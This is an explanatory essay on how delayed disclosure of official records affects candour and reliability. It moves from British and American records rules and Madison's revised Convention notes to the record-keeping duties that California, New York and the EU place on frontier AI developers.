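In October 2007 the government appointed a panel to review the thirty-year rule. Paul Dacre, editor-in-chief of the Daily Mail, chaired it, and the other members were the historian David Cannadine and Joseph Pilling, a retired senior civil servant. Panopticon's *Proposal to Halve Thirty Year Rule* reports that in January 2009 they called the rule "anachronistic and unsustainable" and proposed fifteen years instead. Dacre thought the appearance of secrecy was breeding public cynicism.

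The government settled on a twenty-year delay. In the Ministry of Justice's *Government Response to the 30-Year Rule Review* (2010), it argued that ministers needed private space to consider every option and that officials who feared early disclosure might stop recording ideas properly. It also argued that serving ministers should not have to reargue old disputes because the papers had just been released.

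The ministry conceded that few ministerial careers last more than fifteen years, but said civil service careers often do. An official who drafts an unpopular plan at thirty could be running the department at forty-five, perhaps for ministers who campaigned against the plan. She could still be there at fifty, so a twenty-year rule reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Even thirty years was not always enough, since Margaret Beckett was a junior minister in the 1970s and a minister again in 2009.

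Neither side had evidence of what officials would write under a fifteen-year or a twenty-year lag. At the illustrative discount of 10 percent a year, a reputation at stake in fifteen years is worth 21 percent of what it is worth today, and one at stake in twenty years is worth 12 percent. Both are small, but a discount rate doesn't capture the ministry's main worry, which was about people who would still be in their jobs. The panel admitted that neither number was "beyond argument".

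The panel also warned that records can become less detailed and accurate as demands for earlier disclosure grow. It recommended that the government consider amending the Civil Service Code to explicitly require civil servants to keep full, accurate and impartial records. The ministry replied that other guidance already covered record-keeping, and said it would consider the point when it next reviewed the code. This is the least satisfactory part of its response, because the "chilling effect" it wanted to avoid is partly officials failing to write things down.

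The historian Anthony Seldon thought shortening the 30-year wait at all would cause more problems than it solved. In agendaNi's *From 30 to 20 years*, he argues that it could make government worse, and that historians learn the outlines of events from interviews long before the files open.

### The transition and the exceptions

Departments held at least two million paper files between twenty and thirty years old. To clear them, departments transferred two years' worth of records each year from 2013 until 2022, when they went back to one year's worth, according to the National Archives' *The public records system*. The government expected the first five years to cost about £28 million and gave departments no extra money to cover this.

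The twenty-year rule applied even to papers that officials had written under the thirty-year rule. Governor Lindsey had objected to a similar retroactive change at the Fed in 1993. The ministry answered that the FOI Act had already exposed these papers to disclosure, so a shorter limit was not unfair. But the limit had been cut retroactively once before. An official who wrote a memo in 1960 could expect it to stay closed until about 2010, and the thirty-year rule opened it in about 1990. Officials today therefore have little reason to treat twenty years as a firm promise.

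Some exemptions outlast the twenty years. The government's plan set these limits:

| Type of information | When the exemption ends |
|---|---|
| Policy advice, legal advice, audits, court records and official investigations | After 20 years |
| Commercial interests, and relations between the governments within the UK | After 30 years |
| Communications with the monarch, the heir and the second in line | After 20 years or five years after that person's death, whichever is later |

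Commercial information got the longer period because some infrastructure contracts run for more than twenty years. The government considered extra protection for Cabinet discussions but decided against it.

A department can keep a file beyond twenty years if the minister responsible for public records approves. An advisory council examines these applications, though the government planned to let it spot-check whole classes of files instead of reading them line by line. Before release, departments usually remove the names of junior officials. This protects people who never expected publicity, but readers may learn that someone objected to a policy without learning who.

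### The American 25-year limit

The deliberative process privilege, part of Exemption 5 of the US Freedom of Information Act, lets agencies withhold the opinions and recommendations that officials give before a decision. The National Coalition for History explains that the privilege is meant to let staff write candidly, and that an agency can use it even after announcing the final policy.

Until 2016 the privilege did not expire. The US Congress's *Public Law 114–185* (2016) ended the privilege for records that are at least 25 years old when someone requests them. If an official wrote a memo in March 2001, the agency could claim the privilege against a request in February 2026 but not against one in April. Blanton, Jones and Harper (2016), in *President Obama Signs Freedom of Information Act Improvements Into Law*, call this a "sunset".

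The National Security Archive, a research group, spent years in court trying to obtain a volume of the CIA's internal history of the Bay of Pigs, the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961. A staff historian had drafted the volume in the 1980s, and the courts let the CIA withhold it as a draft. The CIA released it a few months after Congress updated the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) in 2016. The digital-rights group EFF described the release as an early effect of the reforms in *Congress Gives FOIA a Modest but Important Update For Its 50th Birthday* (2016).

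The 25-year limit is weaker than a delayed-release rule. British departments transfer a whole year's files without waiting for requests, but an American agency can wait for one, and people rarely request memos they have never heard of. The limit also doesn't affect other privileges. In November 2026 the Justice Department refused to release its legal analysis of whether President Trump could accept a jet from Qatar. It cited the deliberative process privilege, attorney-client privilege and a separate privilege for advice to the president, according to CBS News' *Justice Department withholds memo on Qatari-donated Air Force One, invoking presidential privilege*. If someone requests that memo in 2050, the limit will rule out only the deliberative process privilege.

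### The president's papers

For about two hundred years, American presidents owned their papers and could do as they liked with them. Salon's *DOJ Presidential Records Act argument threatens to send us back to time* (2026) recounts that Martin Van Buren burned some of his. After Richard Nixon tried to keep control of the tapes and documents that exposed the Watergate scandal, Congress passed the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which made official records public property and required presidents to preserve them.

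The Presidential Records Act allows a departing president to close confidential advice for up to twelve years. The period starts when the president leaves office, so advice from the first week of an eight-year presidency can stay closed for twenty years, and advice from the last week for twelve. The twelve-year period for Ronald Reagan's papers ended in 2001, the year George W. Bush issued his order on past presidents' papers.

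On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions executive agencies treat as binding, declared the entire Presidential Records Act unconstitutional. The White House said it would still preserve records, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Justice Dept. says the Presidential Records Act is unconstitutional*. A federal judge ruled against the administration, which appealed. At the hearing on 16 October, the appeal judges pressed the administration's lawyer on where a president's authority over his work documents would end, Foretek (2026) reports in *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. They do not appear to have ruled by mid-November.

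The administration argues, among other things, that keeping so many records could stop advisers from speaking honestly to the president. The twelve-year restriction already addresses that concern by delaying publication, but the administration objects to having to preserve the documents at all. If it wins, a president could keep or destroy any of them, and the length of the delay would hardly matter.

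A preserved record is also useful while it is closed to the public. John Bellinger, a legal adviser to George W. Bush's National Security Council, told KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026) that he and his colleagues sometimes asked for Bill Clinton's papers. They wanted to know what Clinton and foreign leaders had said to each other, and often there was no other record.

### What British officials said they wrote

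The best evidence on whether disclosure makes officials write less comes from the Constitution Unit at University College London. Between 2007 and 2009 Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover studied the FOI Act's effect on central government and published their findings in *Does FOI Work?* (2010). They interviewed 56 officials in eight departments, along with politicians, journalists and people who had made requests. They also read court rulings, press stories and departments' logs of released information.

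Researchers at University College London looked for signs that freedom of information had led to less frank advice, poorer written records, or outsiders giving the government less information. *Evaluating Freedom of Information*, the university's own summary of the research, says they found no evidence of any of these. When officials failed to record or share something, it was usually for another reason, such as fear of leaks.

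Officials had practical reasons not to worry much about the Freedom of Information Act. Hazell told a government review that they knew the chance of anyone requesting a particular piece of advice was low (Independent Commission on Freedom of Information, *Note of meeting between Lord Burns and Professor Hazell, Constitution Unit, UCL*, 2015). Worthy (2025) recalls in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20* that many also thought they would be in more trouble for having no record than for having one.

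Records did get worse in this period, but departments were also moving from paper files to email and had less money for filing. Under the old system a clerk put each letter in a folder, whereas an email stays in somebody's inbox unless that person decides to file it. Comparing files from before and after 2005 would therefore show a decline even if the Act had not changed anyone's behaviour. The Fed's researchers could compare newcomers with veterans at the same meeting, but the Act applied to every department on the same day, so there is no similar comparison to make between departments.

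Interviews can miss omissions too, because an official who left something out of the record to avoid disclosure would have good reason not to tell a researcher. The Constitution Unit also accepted that written records may sometimes be less full and frank than the advice itself, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2012). If so, historians do not get all of the honest advice that ministers still receive. Democratic Audit's *Disruptive or beneficial?* overstates the case by calling the chilling effect a myth.

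Before 2005, Whitehall officials already expected most of their important papers to open after thirty years. From 2005, a paper might come out much sooner. The Whitehall research therefore comes closer than the Fed studies to comparing a long delay with a short one. But since most papers had only a small chance of early release, it can't show how officials would react if all papers were certain to open after five years.

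### The people who reported a chill

Unlike the officials, many of the ministers who spoke to Hazell's team firmly believed that the Act had made people more guarded. Tony Blair, whose government passed it, later said it made people cautious about recording frank conversations. Jack Straw, a former home secretary, told the House of Commons Justice Committee in 2012 that some departments held meetings without minutes because they feared disclosure. Another witness described ministers switching to their mobile phones.

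These witnesses had an interest in more secrecy, but they also had first-hand experience of such discussions. They and the researchers may both be right, since a routine memo on farm subsidies attracts far less attention than an argument between ministers about a war. Hazell said some officials were very conscious of an order from the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, to release Cabinet minutes on Iraq. The government vetoed the order, but officials had seen how close the minutes came to being published.

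The committee found very little evidence either way and accepted that there might be a problem "at least of perception", according to Local Government Lawyer's *MPs reject wholesale reforms to FOI regime despite "chilling effect" claims*. It recommended no major cut to the Act, which was reasonable for a committee deciding whether to take away a public right. But a mistaken perception still matters when designing a disclosure rule, because a minister who wrongly expects a conversation to be disclosed has the same reason to leave it unrecorded as one who expects it correctly.

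Hazell also mentioned that in countries that exempt all Cabinet papers from disclosure, officials had sometimes attached other documents to Cabinet papers so that the exemption would cover them. This shows that people who know a disclosure rule will arrange their paperwork around it, though it isn't a chilling effect, since the documents still exist.

### Deleted messages

More recent evidence is less reassuring. In 2022 the Information Commissioner reported that ministers and staff at the Department of Health and Social Care had used private email and messaging services extensively during the pandemic, and that the practice was common across government. He concluded that this had put the record at risk, although ministers and staff were not trying to avoid the Act.

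The public inquiry into the pandemic then obtained some of the messages. Vaughan Gething, who later became Wales's first minister, had told colleagues that he was deleting a group's messages because "they can be captured in an FoI". In a Scottish chat, just after someone mentioned FOI, the country's national clinical director called deletion a "pre-bed ritual". Worthy quotes both messages, as well as a Northern Irish inquiry into a failed energy subsidy, which found that people had kept no records of meetings in order to frustrate FOI requests.

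Such statements are better evidence of motive than an interview years later, because the people involved gave their reasons at the time and did not expect researchers to read them. But they come from inquiries into failures and scandals, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often ministers delete messages in ordinary times. Worthy still sees no sign of a chilling effect among civil servants, but he now thinks there is one among senior politicians.

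A fixed delay before release might have removed Gething's stated reason for deleting the messages, which was that someone could request them straight away. But it would not have made him keep them, because deleting messages is easy and a politician loses nothing by it unless someone enforces a duty to retain them.

### After the people concerned have gone

By the time a government file is opened after thirty years, voters can seldom punish anyone for what is in it. During the miners' strike of 1984–85, the union leader Arthur Scargill claimed that the government secretly planned to close more than 70 coal mines. The government and the National Coal Board, the state company that ran the mines, said they wanted to close 20. In January 2014 the National Archives released a note of a September 1983 meeting at Downing Street. According to the note, the board's chairman, Ian MacGregor, had in mind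 closing 75 mines over three years.

The note only partly vindicates Scargill. The plan was to deal with each pit separately and draw up no list, so ministers who denied having a list could claim to be telling the truth. But the public figure of twenty gave little indication of what they had been discussing. By 2014 MacGregor was dead, as were Margaret Thatcher, the prime minister, and Peter Walker, her energy secretary. The miners had lost the strike 29 years earlier, and most of the pits had closed.

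Those at the meeting had agreed not to circulate the note. A week later an official suggested that the same small group should keep meeting but put nothing in writing about its understanding with MacGregor. The group could expect its papers to stay closed for thirty years, and nobody could make an FOI request for more than another twenty. A leak before or during a strike was a much more urgent danger than a historian reading the papers in 2014, which fits the Constitution Unit's finding about leaks. A thirty-year delay therefore did not guarantee a full record.

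Sometimes an institution can still answer for the actions of people who have left. Two other documents that became public in January 2014 showed that a British officer had advised India before its army assaulted the Golden Temple in Amritsar in 1984. The prime minister ordered an investigation, and the foreign secretary reported the results to Parliament within weeks. The government then commissioned Allan's review of how departments release old papers and withhold material that could do harm.

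Former ministers can publish memoirs long before the files open. The Dacre panel wanted an independent review of the rules on memoirs, but the government thought another full review unnecessary and agreed with MPs that a fixed waiting period would be difficult to apply. So for many years the public depends largely on what participants choose to disclose in their books or in the interviews that Seldon considered sufficient for historians. The ministers at the 1983 meeting, for example, had no reason to volunteer the figure of 75.

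## The sealed record of the 1787 Constitutional Convention

James Madison, a Virginia delegate to the convention that wrote the US Constitution, took the fullest notes of its debates and kept them until he died in 1836. Congress bought them from his widow and published them in 1840, 53 years after the convention. Lawyers and judges have cited them ever since as evidence of what the drafters meant. The delegates never set a release date, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a fixed delay affects candour. The case is more useful for judging how far to trust a record published so late.

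### The secrecy rule

Fifty-five delegates from twelve states attended the Convention, which met in Philadelphia from May to September 1787. Congress had asked them to revise the Articles of Confederation, the agreement that then joined the states, but they wrote a new constitution instead.

On 29 May the delegates adopted a rule that "nothing spoken in the House be printed, or otherwise published, or communicated without leave". Only members could inspect the official journal, and they needed permission to copy from it, according to the text in Quill Project's *U.S. Constitutional Convention 1787 (2021 Edition)* (2021). Teaching American History's *Prioritizing Secrecy* recounts that the delegates adopted the rules without debate and mostly obeyed the one on secrecy. Closed sessions were normal at the time. The Washington Times (2016) lists the British House of Commons among the legislatures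 that shut out spectators and kept no verbatim record.

George Mason of Virginia worried that a record of members' opinions "would be an obstacle to a change of them on conviction". In 2014, Kevin Warsh gave the Bank of England much the same reason for a long delay before releasing records. Madison told James Monroe that the secrecy rule would secure "the requisite freedom of discussion" and prevent false reports from spreading. Thomas Jefferson, who was in France, disagreed. In a letter quoted in Teaching American History's *The Rules of the Convention*, he called the rule an "abominable" precedent and blamed the delegates' "ignorance of the value of public discussions".

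Madison's side of the argument became the standard account. In an April 1830 entry in *Journal*, Sparks explained that members' opinions had at first been crude and varied, and that "much was to be gained by a yielding and accommodating spirit". By then the Constitution had lasted four decades, so it was easy to credit the delegates' method. No open convention had attempted the same task, so nobody could say whether publicity would have ruined the attempt. The delegates' freedom to change their minds also makes the record harder to use, because a speech from June may not express what a delegate believed when he signed in September.

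### What survived and when it came out

The Convention's secretary, William Jackson, kept a journal of motions and a tally of how each state voted. On the last day he burned "all the loose scraps of paper" and gave the rest to George Washington, who had presided.

Bilder (2012), in *How Bad Were the Official Records of the Federal Convention?*, found no recorded vote on whether to publish the Convention's official records. Only Madison's notes describe a discussion of what to do with them. In his account, Rufus King of Massachusetts suggested destroying the records or leaving them with Washington, since opponents of the Constitution might make "bad use" of them. James Wilson of Pennsylvania wanted to keep them so that they could be used to contradict false claims.

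Madison added that the Convention told Washington to hold the papers "subject to the order of Congress, if ever formed under the Constitution". The historian Max Farrand, who published the standard collection of the Convention's records in 1911, repeated this as fact in *Farrand on the Federal Convention of 1787*. But Jackson recorded no such resolution, and Bilder points out that Madison crossed out a shorter, unfinished entry and wrote this one in its place. Our knowledge of even the instructions for keeping the record therefore depends on one member's revised notes.

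At least eight delegates took their own notes. *A Concise Guide to the Records of the Federal Constitutional Convention* (Maggs, 2012) gives the dates for the main records.

| Record | What it covers | Year of publication | Years after the Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official journal | Motions and votes by state | 1819 | 32 |
| Notes of Robert Yates of New York | Debates from 31 May to 5 July | 1821 | 34 |
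| Madison's notes | Debates on every day of the Convention | 1840 | 53 |

The journal disappointed people who wanted to know what individual delegates had thought. *Letter from Jared Sparks to James Madison (1831)* calls it "a very skeleton of dry bones". Sparks was writing a life of the delegate Gouverneur Morris and could not work out Morris's views from the journal.

Madison's notes are much fuller but still leave out most of what people said. The historian James Hutson calculated that Madison averaged 2,740 words per session in June, the month he wrote most. A person could read that many words aloud in about 15 minutes, which is about 5 percent of a session if it lasted five hours.

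The records also differ. On 18 July the delegates voted on which cases federal courts could hear. Jackson's journal describes these as cases arising under "laws passed by the general Legislature", which suggests statutes only. Madison wrote "Natl. laws", which could include law made by judges, so lawyers can cite the records for either reading.

### Disputes before publication

By 1791, members of Congress were arguing about what the Convention had meant. Madison opposed a bill to create a national bank and told the House of Representatives that he clearly remembered the Convention rejecting a power to charter corporations. Elbridge Gerry, who had also been a delegate, replied that members' memories differed and that there had been no such motion.

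President Washington asked his cabinet for advice. Jefferson, now secretary of state, wrote that the delegates had refused the power partly because it would have allowed Congress to set up a bank. Jefferson had not attended the Convention, and Bilder concludes that he used Madison's notes selectively. In those notes, King predicted that people in Philadelphia and New York would connect the power with a bank, while people elsewhere would think of monopolies. Wilson disagreed.

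Alexander Hamilton, the treasury secretary and a former delegate, seems to have looked at Jackson's tallies. They show only that a motion about incorporation for "Canals &c." lost by eight states to three. Hamilton reported that accounts of the motion and of the reasons for rejecting it varied so much that "no inference whatever can be drawn from it". He reported this less than four years after the Convention, when many of the delegates were still in politics.

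The next dispute, in 1796, concerned the Jay Treaty with Britain. Madison and his allies in the House wanted a say over the treaty and asked for the papers from the negotiations. On 19 March, Washington deposited the Convention's journal with the State Department after holding it for eight and a half years. Eleven days later, he cited it in a message refusing the House's request. He pointed out that the Convention had voted in August 1787 to reject a proposal that no treaty should bind the country until a law ratified it.

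Madison now argued that delegates' recollections were not a proper guide to the Constitution, although he had relied on his own in 1791. He asked what "this abstract vote" amounted to. He complained privately to Jefferson that Washington should have kept the journal "sacred" until some competent authority called for it. But Madison had copied the journal in 1789, and scholars did not learn of his copy until 1930.

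The public could not see the record, but the people fighting over it could. Bilder thinks the vote that Washington cited was relevant, but Washington still chose when to reveal it. If a release date had been fixed in 1787, he would not have had that choice. Everyone outside this small group had to interpret the Constitution without the record. The earliest Supreme Court citation of Madison's notes that Maggs gives is from 1854, more than sixty years after judges began deciding constitutional cases.

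In 1799 Jefferson urged Madison to publish his notes of the Convention. Madison refused, predicting that other people's reports "would perhaps be made out & mustered for the occasion". He saw those rival reports as a danger, but readers could also have used them to check his notes. Gerry had been able to contradict Madison in person in 1791, but by the time the notes were published in 1840, no delegate was alive to say whether Madison had reported them fairly.

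### How Bilder dated the revisions

Historians had long known that Madison edited his notes, but Bilder (2015) argued in *Madison's Hand* that he did so far more than they had realised. She also argued that he began the notes as a diary of political strategy, mainly for Jefferson, and only later turned them into a record for posterity. In *A Biography of Madison's Notes of Debates*, Rakove (2016) identifies these as her two main hypotheses.

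Rakove writes that she examined the manuscript sheet by sheet, sorted the sheets into groups that Madison seemed to have written at different times, and compared their watermarks with those in some of his letters. If, for example, notes on a debate in August 1787 are on paper that otherwise appears only in letters from 1789, Madison probably wrote that sheet long after the debate. She also used a copy that John Wayles Eppes, Jefferson's future son-in-law, made in the 1790s. Words that are in Madison's manuscript but missing from the copy may be later additions.

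Bilder concluded that Madison wrote the notes for 22 August to 17 September around the autumn of 1789, when he also copied the journal. He had joined three important committees late in the Convention, and she thinks he no longer had time to write up his rough notes. When he did write them up, he used the journal to fill in motions and votes he had missed.

Bilder also argues that Madison replaced the original sheets of some of his own speeches with rewritten ones. The historian Stuart Leibiger summarises these changes in Commonplace's *James Madison*. Madison had wanted a strong executive, an aristocratic Senate and a congressional veto over state laws. By 1790 he and Jefferson believed that Hamilton was trying to bring back monarchy, and Bilder says Madison toned down the speeches that made him sound like Hamilton. She also suspects that he added criticisms of slavery he had never made at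 the Convention.

Her most disputed claim concerns Madison's best-known idea, that a large republic makes it harder for a majority to oppress a minority. She argues that he worked it out late in 1787 and afterwards added it to his record of his June speeches. Part of her evidence is that other note-takers did not record him saying it. That alone is weak evidence, because their notes were much thinner than his.

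These findings matter to anyone who quotes Madison's notes to prove what the framers intended. According to the journal Starting Points, Abraham Lincoln and Frederick Douglass used the notes to argue that the Constitution was anti-slavery, while the abolitionist Wendell Phillips published extracts to prove the opposite. If Bilder is right about the speeches on slavery, those speeches are evidence of how Madison later wanted to appear, and no delegate heard them before voting.

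The revisions also make it harder to check one record against another. Maggs sensibly advises basing claims on notes by more than one delegate. But Quill Project's *Commentary Collections* reports that Farrand had noticed by 1911 that Madison corrected his notes to match the journal and added details from Yates. Where Madison agrees with either of them, he may have been copying. Many speeches can't be checked this way because Madison's notes are the only source.

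### The case for trusting the notes

Uzzell (2021) replies forcefully in *Madison's Offering at Clio's Altar*. Critics have accused Madison of falsifying hundreds of passages, she writes, but "not one allegation rests on verifiable evidence". She sees no sign of deliberate deceit in the thousands of visible revisions and considers his mistakes historically insignificant. Madison said he usually wrote up his rough notes every day. Bilder supposes he did so twice a week, which would have given him time to adjust earlier speeches in light of later events. Uzzell finds no real evidence for this, and Leibiger also doubts it.

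Leibiger calls Madison's notes the best source on the Convention. He thinks Madison, whose opponents often misrepresented him, was probably trying to clarify his views when he revised the notes. That is plausible, but a clarification can also mislead. Readers who want to know what the other delegates heard need the notes as they stood before the revisions.

Uzzell accepts that Madison could not have written the surviving sheets for the last quarter of the Convention while it was meeting. Bilder thinks these sheets replaced rough notes, while Uzzell thinks they replaced a proper first draft, which Madison recopied to fit in material from the journal. Watermarks can't settle this because they only help date the surviving paper, and the dispute is about what was written on the lost sheets. Even a hash commitment from 1787 would show only that the text had changed.

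Both early disputes involved events in that last quarter. The motion about canals came on 14 September. If Madison wrote up that debate in the autumn of 1789, more than a year before the fight over the bank, he was probably not trying to win that fight, though he may have forgotten things in two years. The treaty vote came on 23 August. Bilder notes that Madison ended his entry for that day by suggesting the interpretation he would argue for in 1796. He may have written this in 1789, before he needed the argument, or added it after 1796 to justify his position. Someone reading a printed edition can't tell which, and Bilder warns that even the microfilm of the official records blurs the difference between original words and later insertions.

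Law & Liberty's *Does Inaccuracy in Madison's Notes Matter?* says the answer depends on the kind of originalism a person favours. Originalists want judges to follow the Constitution's original meaning. The notes matter most to those who look for the drafters' intentions. They matter less to those who ask how the public would have understood the words, since the public had not seen the notes. Madison himself said in 1796 that the state ratifying conventions were a better guide to the Constitution's meaning than the convention that drafted it.

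Maggs thinks Madison's notes are most reliable for the general ideas behind a debate and least reliable for exact words. For example, they leave no doubt that the clause counting three-fifths of "other Persons" for representation referred to slaves. In a 1973 case about President Nixon, a judge cited Gouverneur Morris's remark that courts would try a president "after" an impeachment trial, and took it to mean that no prosecution could come first. But Madison may have chosen the word "after" himself while shortening a longer speech.

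## What frontier AI developers keep, publish and are made to disclose

The law now requires AI developers to keep some safety documents, mostly published frameworks and test results. California and New York have each passed an act covering the most capable models, and the European Union has a code of practice that developers can sign to show compliance with its AI Act. None of the three clearly requires developers to keep records of the arguments behind a safety decision, and none sets a date for publishing them. Outsiders have learned about such arguments largely from people who fell out with a company. For example, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and a lawsuit later made some of the files public.

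### California's five years

A hypothetical developer promises in its safety framework to run a three-week trial of each new model, in which biologists check whether the model could help someone make a weapon. In March the company drops the trial and relies on automated tests. Two researchers object by email. A manager replies that recent trials found nothing the automated tests had missed, and adds that a rival is about to launch.

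The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, would require this company to publish the new framework and a justification for the change within 30 days. The duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

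The company could truthfully write that the trial had stopped producing new information, and not mention the rival. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The omission might count as misleading, but the attorney general would need the emails to prove it, and the act does not require the company to keep them.

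SB 53 sets only one explicit retention period, which applies to redacted documents. A developer may redact a published document to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The act doesn't specify who may read that text during those five years or require anyone to publish it afterwards.

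After five years the Fed publishes its transcripts, whereas a Californian developer may delete the text it redacted. The duty to keep that text for five years may also be hard to enforce. The act sets fines of up to $1 million for failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident or breaking one's own framework. It does not list losing a redacted passage, although a court might treat that as one of the listed violations.

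California officials receive some material that the public does not. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Both reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the exemption has no end date. The federal privilege for deliberations, by contrast, ends once a record is 25 years old.

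The whistleblower rules in SB 53 come closest to recording internal disagreement. A large developer must give employees who work on these risks a way to raise concerns anonymously inside the company, and must update the employee monthly on the investigation. Officers and directors must see the concerns and the company's responses at least once a quarter, unless they are the ones accused.

This should leave some trace of the objections, even if it is anonymous. But employees can use the channel only if they believe in good faith that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger to the public or has broken the act. The two researchers who thought the trial was worth keeping might not qualify. The act also sets no retention period for the exchange.

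### What New York dropped

New York's legislature first passed a stronger retention duty. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), or RAISE Act, would have required a large developer to keep an unredacted copy of its safety protocol, "including records and dates of any updates or revisions", for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years. The developer would also have had to keep, for the same period, test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. The attorney general and the state's homeland security division could have read the protocol on request, with redactions only where federal law required them.

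The governor signed that version on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026) replaced the earlier text with one close to California's and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The final wording is in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires developers to justify material changes within 30 days and keep redacted passages for five years. It drops the earlier text's requirement to keep a history of revisions and the attorney general's right to read the full protocol on request.

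Suppose a developer publishes a redacted framework in January 2027 for a model deployed until the end of 2030. Under the earlier text, it would have had to keep the full version, with its revisions, until the end of 2035. Under the final text, it can delete the redacted passages in January 2032 if the five years run from publication; the law does not specify when they start.

The California Legislature had earlier passed a similar bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047). It would have required developers to keep an unredacted protocol and its revisions for the same period and give the attorney general access. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Legislators in both states had therefore voted to require a version history that a state lawyer could inspect, but neither requirement became law.

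Even those texts would probably have left out most of the argument. A record of a revision might contain only the old wording, the new wording and the date. On a generous reading, it could also include the memo proposing the change, but probably not the emails opposing it.

A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services will administer the act and may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. No one has yet tested whether that power could extend to internal deliberations.

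### The European code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which concerns general-purpose AI, comes closer to covering deliberation. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models, according to the Commission's *GPAI code of practice*. Companies that sign must keep track of the "key decisions" in how they assess and reduce systemic risk, the code's term for the large-scale dangers of such models, and must show these decisions to the Commission's AI Office if it asks.

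In the invented example, the AI Office could ask why the company dropped the trial with biologists. It might receive only the decision and a paragraph of reasons, because the code does not require signatories to keep records of objections or rejected options.

The code's retention periods don't clearly cover key decisions either. Signatories must keep descriptions of a model's design, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after it goes on the market, and records of serious incidents for at least five. The code gives no period for key decisions, and a signatory may wait until the AI Office asks before compiling a record of them. A company that waits two years may write its reasons with knowledge it lacked when it made the decision. Madison also wrote his account of the last weeks of the Constitutional Convention with hindsight.

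Each signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers a model's risks acceptable, with no redactions except those required by national security law. When the company updates the report, it must add a log of how and why it did so and give the AI Office access within five business days. That is much faster than any central bank releases its transcripts, but the log contains the company's official reasons. The company has to publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

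The code also lists signs of a healthy attitude to risk inside a company, including staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. A company that ran such a survey before and after adopting a disclosure rule would produce more direct evidence about candor than researchers have for the Fed, where they had to infer candor from transcripts.

The table compares the four texts.

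| Text | What developers must keep | Who may read the unpublished part | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Redacted passages, for five years | Nobody named | Framework, reasons for material changes, summaries of risk assessments |
| New York, final text | Redacted passages, for five years | Nobody named | The same as in California |
| New York, replaced text | Full protocol with revisions, and test records, for deployment plus five years | Attorney general and homeland security division, for the protocol | Redacted protocol |
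| EU code | Technical documentation for ten years, incident records for five, key decisions for no stated period | AI Office | Summaries, where necessary |

### Outsiders who read without publishing

A company can also let a few outsiders read its reasoning while keeping it from everyone else. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, rewrote its safety framework in February 2026 and now produces Risk Reports, which describe the dangers it sees in its models and how far its safeguards address them. In some circumstances, the framework calls for outside experts to read a report with few or no redactions and publish a review. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to embed outside evaluators.

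A reviewer who reads a finished report can test its reasoning but may never learn which objections its writers left out. An evaluator inside the company could learn this if allowed to attend meetings and read drafts. Kevin Warsh did a similar job for the Bank of England in 2014, when he described how freely members argued but did not reveal what any of them had said.

The discipline effect should be stronger with an outside evaluator than with a historian who reads the records five years later, but the conformity effect could be stronger too, particularly if a bad report might delay a launch. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to stay also has reason to be tactful. Outside access doesn't preserve records, so if the company deletes its messages after the evaluator leaves, nobody can check what the evaluator saw or missed.

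### What OpenAI disclosed about the dismissal

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, they announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had hindered their work, but they gave no examples. Most of the company's employees threatened to leave, and within five days he had an agreement to return under a largely new board.

On 8 March 2024, sixteen weeks after the board dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI published a short summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm had interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. It found that the old board had lost trust in Altman and had acted within its discretion, but that his conduct had not required his removal. It also found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not led to the decision. OpenAI did not publish the evidence for these findings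 with the summary.

In a podcast interview that May, Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, said he had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes on several occasions. Bret Taylor, the company's new chairman, replied that the review had found safety was not the reason for the dismissal.

Both accounts could be accurate. A director who believes a chief executive misdescribed a safety check might vote to dismiss him for misleading the board, without thinking any product is dangerous. People who want to judge OpenAI's safety decisions need to know whether this happened. To find out, they would have to know what the directors said to each other in the weeks before the vote.

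### What the lawsuit opened

Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its first years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026). He left in 2018 and sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had exploited his support for a nonprofit and then turned the nonprofit into a business that could make them rich. OpenAI replied that he was trying to help his own AI company, xAI.

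OpenAI and Musk both made old documents public. In March 2024 OpenAI released emails to show that Musk had known about its plans. In one, from January 2016, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever argued that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI, and Musk agreed. In November 2024 Musk's court filings revealed another email, in which Sutskever worried that OpenAI's proposed structure could give Musk lasting control over a powerful AI system.

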